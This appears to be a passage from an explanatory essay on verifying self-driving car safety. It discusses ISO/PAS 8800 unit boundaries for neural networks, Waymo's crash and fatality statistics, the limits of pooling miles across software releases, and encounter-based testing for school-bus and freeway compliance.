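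Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. ISO 26262's unit requirements, unit tests and coverage all assume that developers know where one unit ends and the next begins. Developers could treat the whole network as a single unit, which is simple but makes a "unit test" a test of nearly the entire driving function. They could instead draw the boundary where the network produces an output with a meaning, such as a list of objects, and place requirements on that output. Drawing it around a single layer or neuron would achieve little, because nobody can state what a given neuron should output for a picture of a school bus.

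An intermediate output only helps if the car uses it. Developers can add an output for "stop arm extended" to an end-to-end network and measure that it is right 99.9 percent of the time, even though the network plans the path from other information. To check whether the path depends on the stop arm, testers could edit a recorded scene so that the arm is folded in and the lights are off, then compare the paths. The car should wait in the original scene and drive on in the edited one. This test is the reverse of the Waterloo invariants, which require the output to stay the same, and testers can run it without looking inside the network. The edited scene must be realistic, but the expected result is beyond dispute.

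### Judging the whole car by its crashes

Some companies and regulators would prefer to focus less on components and more on results. Waymo has the most data for this approach. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent.

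The analysis compares Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo uses the crashes it has to report to NHTSA for its own cars, and police-reported crashes in the areas where it operates for human drivers, adjusted for crashes that people don't report. It also tries to match the kinds of road and parts of each city where its cars drive, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

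Chance can't explain a difference of that size. If human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and 82 percent fewer is about 194. Random variation would typically change that number by about 14. The remaining doubts are about the comparison with human drivers. It relies on an estimate of unreported human crashes, and if that estimate is too high, the robotaxis look safer than they are. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to turn an 82 percent reduction into none. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Even so, the crash comparison is much better evidence about harm than any average precision or recall figure.

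Deaths are a different matter because they are so rare. The United States has about 1.1 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse takes

$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{1.1\times10^{-8}}\approx 272\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Waymo's total is almost exactly that. But its record isn't free of deaths if every crash that involves one of its cars counts. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of waiting vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. Nobody would blame the robotaxi for standing at a red light, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to apply one rule to both sides. A single death raises the distance required to about 430 million miles.

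The test can also fail a safe fleet. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 272 million miles, and one death is enough to fail. So a death doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and Waymo's record so far isn't enough to show whether they are.

### New software, old miles

The calculation assumes that the software stayed the same for all the miles. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and drove about 170 million more over the following year, or roughly 3.4 million a week. At that pace, one version of the software would have to stay in service for a year and a half to collect 272 million miles, and Waymo replaces its software far more often than that.

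The release that passed school buses was on most of the fleet for about seven weeks, from mid-September to early November 2025, and drove about 14 million miles at 2 million miles a week. Even without any deaths, that distance would show only that the release's death rate was below 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the national figure. To show more than that, Waymo has to argue that the release resembled its predecessors. That argument would usually be right, since most of the software stays the same between versions, but in this case the change in predictions led the cars to pass school buses.

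Earlier miles are best treated as evidence of how Waymo develops and releases software. If dozens of releases in a row have had few injury crashes, the next one probably will too. But an average over many releases can hide a bad one. The 14 million miles driven in those seven weeks are about 5 percent of the 270 million total, so if injury crashes had doubled during that time, the overall reduction would have been 81 percent instead of 82.

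A breach of a single rule is even easier to overlook in crash statistics. A company could cut its injury crashes by 82 percent while illegally passing every stopped school bus in Austin. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so the violations added nothing to the crash statistics. If one illegal passing in 1,000 injured a child, the Austin rate of 1.5 a week would lead to about one injury every 13 years. On the figures assumed above, the national fleet has two or three injury crashes a week from all causes, so the extra risk to children would never be visible among them.

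Whether that would be acceptable is partly an ethical question. Someone who cares only about the total number of injuries might accept it. But the children at the bus stop bear a risk that the law specifically forbids, while fewer crashes elsewhere benefit passengers who are mostly different people. ISO 26262 tends to favor protecting the children, because it sets a safety goal for each hazard, and a good result on one doesn't make up for a failure on another.

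### Counting encounters instead of miles

Compliance with a school bus rule can be measured much faster than a fatality rate, which takes years. Suppose the requirement is that the car, including any remote assistant, illegally passes a stopped bus in at most one of 1,000 encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, the company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which it could stage in simulation and on closed roads before every release. Common faults take fewer encounters to find. If the August 2025 release illegally passed the bus in one of 50 encounters, a test of 150 suitable encounters would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault.

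Each encounter would have to last until the bus folds in its stop arm, or the test would miss a car that stops and then drives on. The encounters should also take place at many different locations, with buses ahead of the car and coming towards it, and with other drivers passing. The law does not allow even one violation in 1,000 encounters, so every violation in a test would need an investigation, as a failed unit test does under ISO 26262. The one-in-1,000 figure only limits how much doubt may remain after a test with no violations.

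California could use the same approach for freeways. The DMV will lift its restrictions when Waymo has shown "effective corrective actions", and according to Potter it wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Neither condition has a pass criterion. The autumn's rate of closed-lane incidents was also about 1.5 a week. If the DMV asked for a tenth of that rate, Waymo would need some 20 weeks of driverless freeway service without an incident, which the ban rules out in California. But the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it can deliberately send those cars to roadworks. A numerical requirement based on closures encountered would let both sides know when the testing is finished.
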